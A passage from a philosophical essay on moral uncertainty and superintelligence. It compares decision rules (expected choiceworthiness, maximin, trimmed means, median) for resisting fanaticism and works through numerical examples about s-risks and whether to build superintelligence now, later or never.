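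They prove that MEC is Pascalian. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst score on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian. In the running example, maximin recommends forgoing superintelligence given any nonzero credence in strict negative utilitarianism, even without amplification.

Szabo and colleagues' first alternative is a trimmed mean. For each option, a person ranks the theories from lowest score to highest. The person removes theories from the bottom as long as the total credence removed stays within k, then does the same from the top. The option's value is the average of the remaining scores, weighted by credence. They prove that this rule is not fanatical for credences up to k, but is fanatical for any higher limit.

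Their other alternative is to trim as much as possible, which leaves the median, the score with at most half of the credence below it and at most half above. They prove that this rule is not fanatical for any k below 50%.

Suppose someone has 40% credence in classical utilitarianism and 35% in a theory that uses the same unit of happiness but gives suffering a weight of 20. The remaining 25% is in strict negative utilitarianism, with its values multiplied by a million. Under the second theory, building now scores −50 and building later scores 30.

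| Rule | Build now | Build later | Forgo | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | −1,250,000 | −125,000 | 0 | Forgo |
| Trimmed mean, k = 10% | −1,250,000 | −125,000 | 0 | Forgo |
| Trimmed mean, k = 25% | 0.7 | 35.1 | 0 | Build later |
| Median | −50 | 30 | 0 | Build later |

Trimming 10% changes nothing, because the rule removes only whole theories and the extreme theory has more than 10% credence. Trimming 25% removes that theory. At that level of trimming, a person whose credence in the extreme theory rose from 25% to 26% would therefore switch from building superintelligence later to giving it up for good.

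The median has the opposite fault when there are only two theories, because it follows whichever one has more than half the credence. If the two are classical and strict negative utilitarianism, a small majority for the classical view would mean building now, even if doing so would be an atrocity according to the other. Szabo and colleagues admit that this may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way. They favour moderate trimming, but leave open how much.

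Trimming also affects the unmultiplied case. If k is 10%, the person still builds now when their credence in strict negative utilitarianism is below 55%, and builds later when it is between 55% and 90%. Once it reaches 90%, the rule drops classical utilitarianism, so the person forgoes superintelligence from that point rather than from 98.75%. A rule designed to limit the influence of extreme theories thus makes forgoing easier to justify for people who are nearly certain that only suffering counts.

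### Whether the case against building needs small numbers

Concern about s-risks doesn't have to be fanatical. In the running example, the chance of astronomical suffering is 5%, which is higher than many risks that people insure against. If a theory gives suffering a weight of 100 and shares a unit of happiness with classical utilitarianism, forgoing superintelligence beats building it now once credence in that theory passes about 9%. Neither number is tiny, so someone who refuses to act on one-in-a-million chances could still accept the argument.

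A small credence in an extreme view is much less likely to justify a permanent ban if humanity could build superintelligence later. Forgoing it forever then requires 80% credence in the same theory, or 98.75% in strict negative utilitarianism with a shared unit of suffering. If someone has only a few percent credence in suffering-focused views and still concludes that humanity should forgo superintelligence forever, they are probably relying on enormous or infinite stakes.

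Published arguments differ in how much they depend on small probabilities. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, s-risks are not much less likely than AI-caused extinction, so the case for taking them seriously doesn't rest on a remote possibility. Knutsson's argument about consent doesn't involve multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction does rely on a small probability, because the long miserable future is very unlikely in both of his models.

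Forethought's view that limits how good a future can be, but not how bad, is sensitive to small chances in the same way. With its illustrative values, a one-in-20,000 chance of the worst future cancels out a 50% chance of the best. Small credences can also favour expansion. In Greaves and Ord's example of space settlement, a credence of only about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settling.

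Whether Mogensen's one in 10^18 chance of a tortured life is another such case depends on whether each person's chance is independent. If it is, and there are 10^28 future people, it is practically certain that close to ten billion of them will suffer this way, so it would be a mistake to ignore the risk because each person's chance is tiny. If the figure instead means a one in 10^18 chance that everyone is tortured, the expected number is the same, but the argument does depend on a remote possibility.

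The likelihood of s-risks also depends on how bad they have to be, since an outcome can meet the usual definition and still be much less bad than −100 on the running example's scale. If the chance of the worst s-risks is 0.01% instead of 5%, building now is better than forgoing even on a theory with a suffering weight of 100. Forgoing would still be better on a theory with a weight of a million and the same unit of happiness as the other theories, and under MEC a credence of 0.5% in that theory would be enough to make forgoing the better choice overall.
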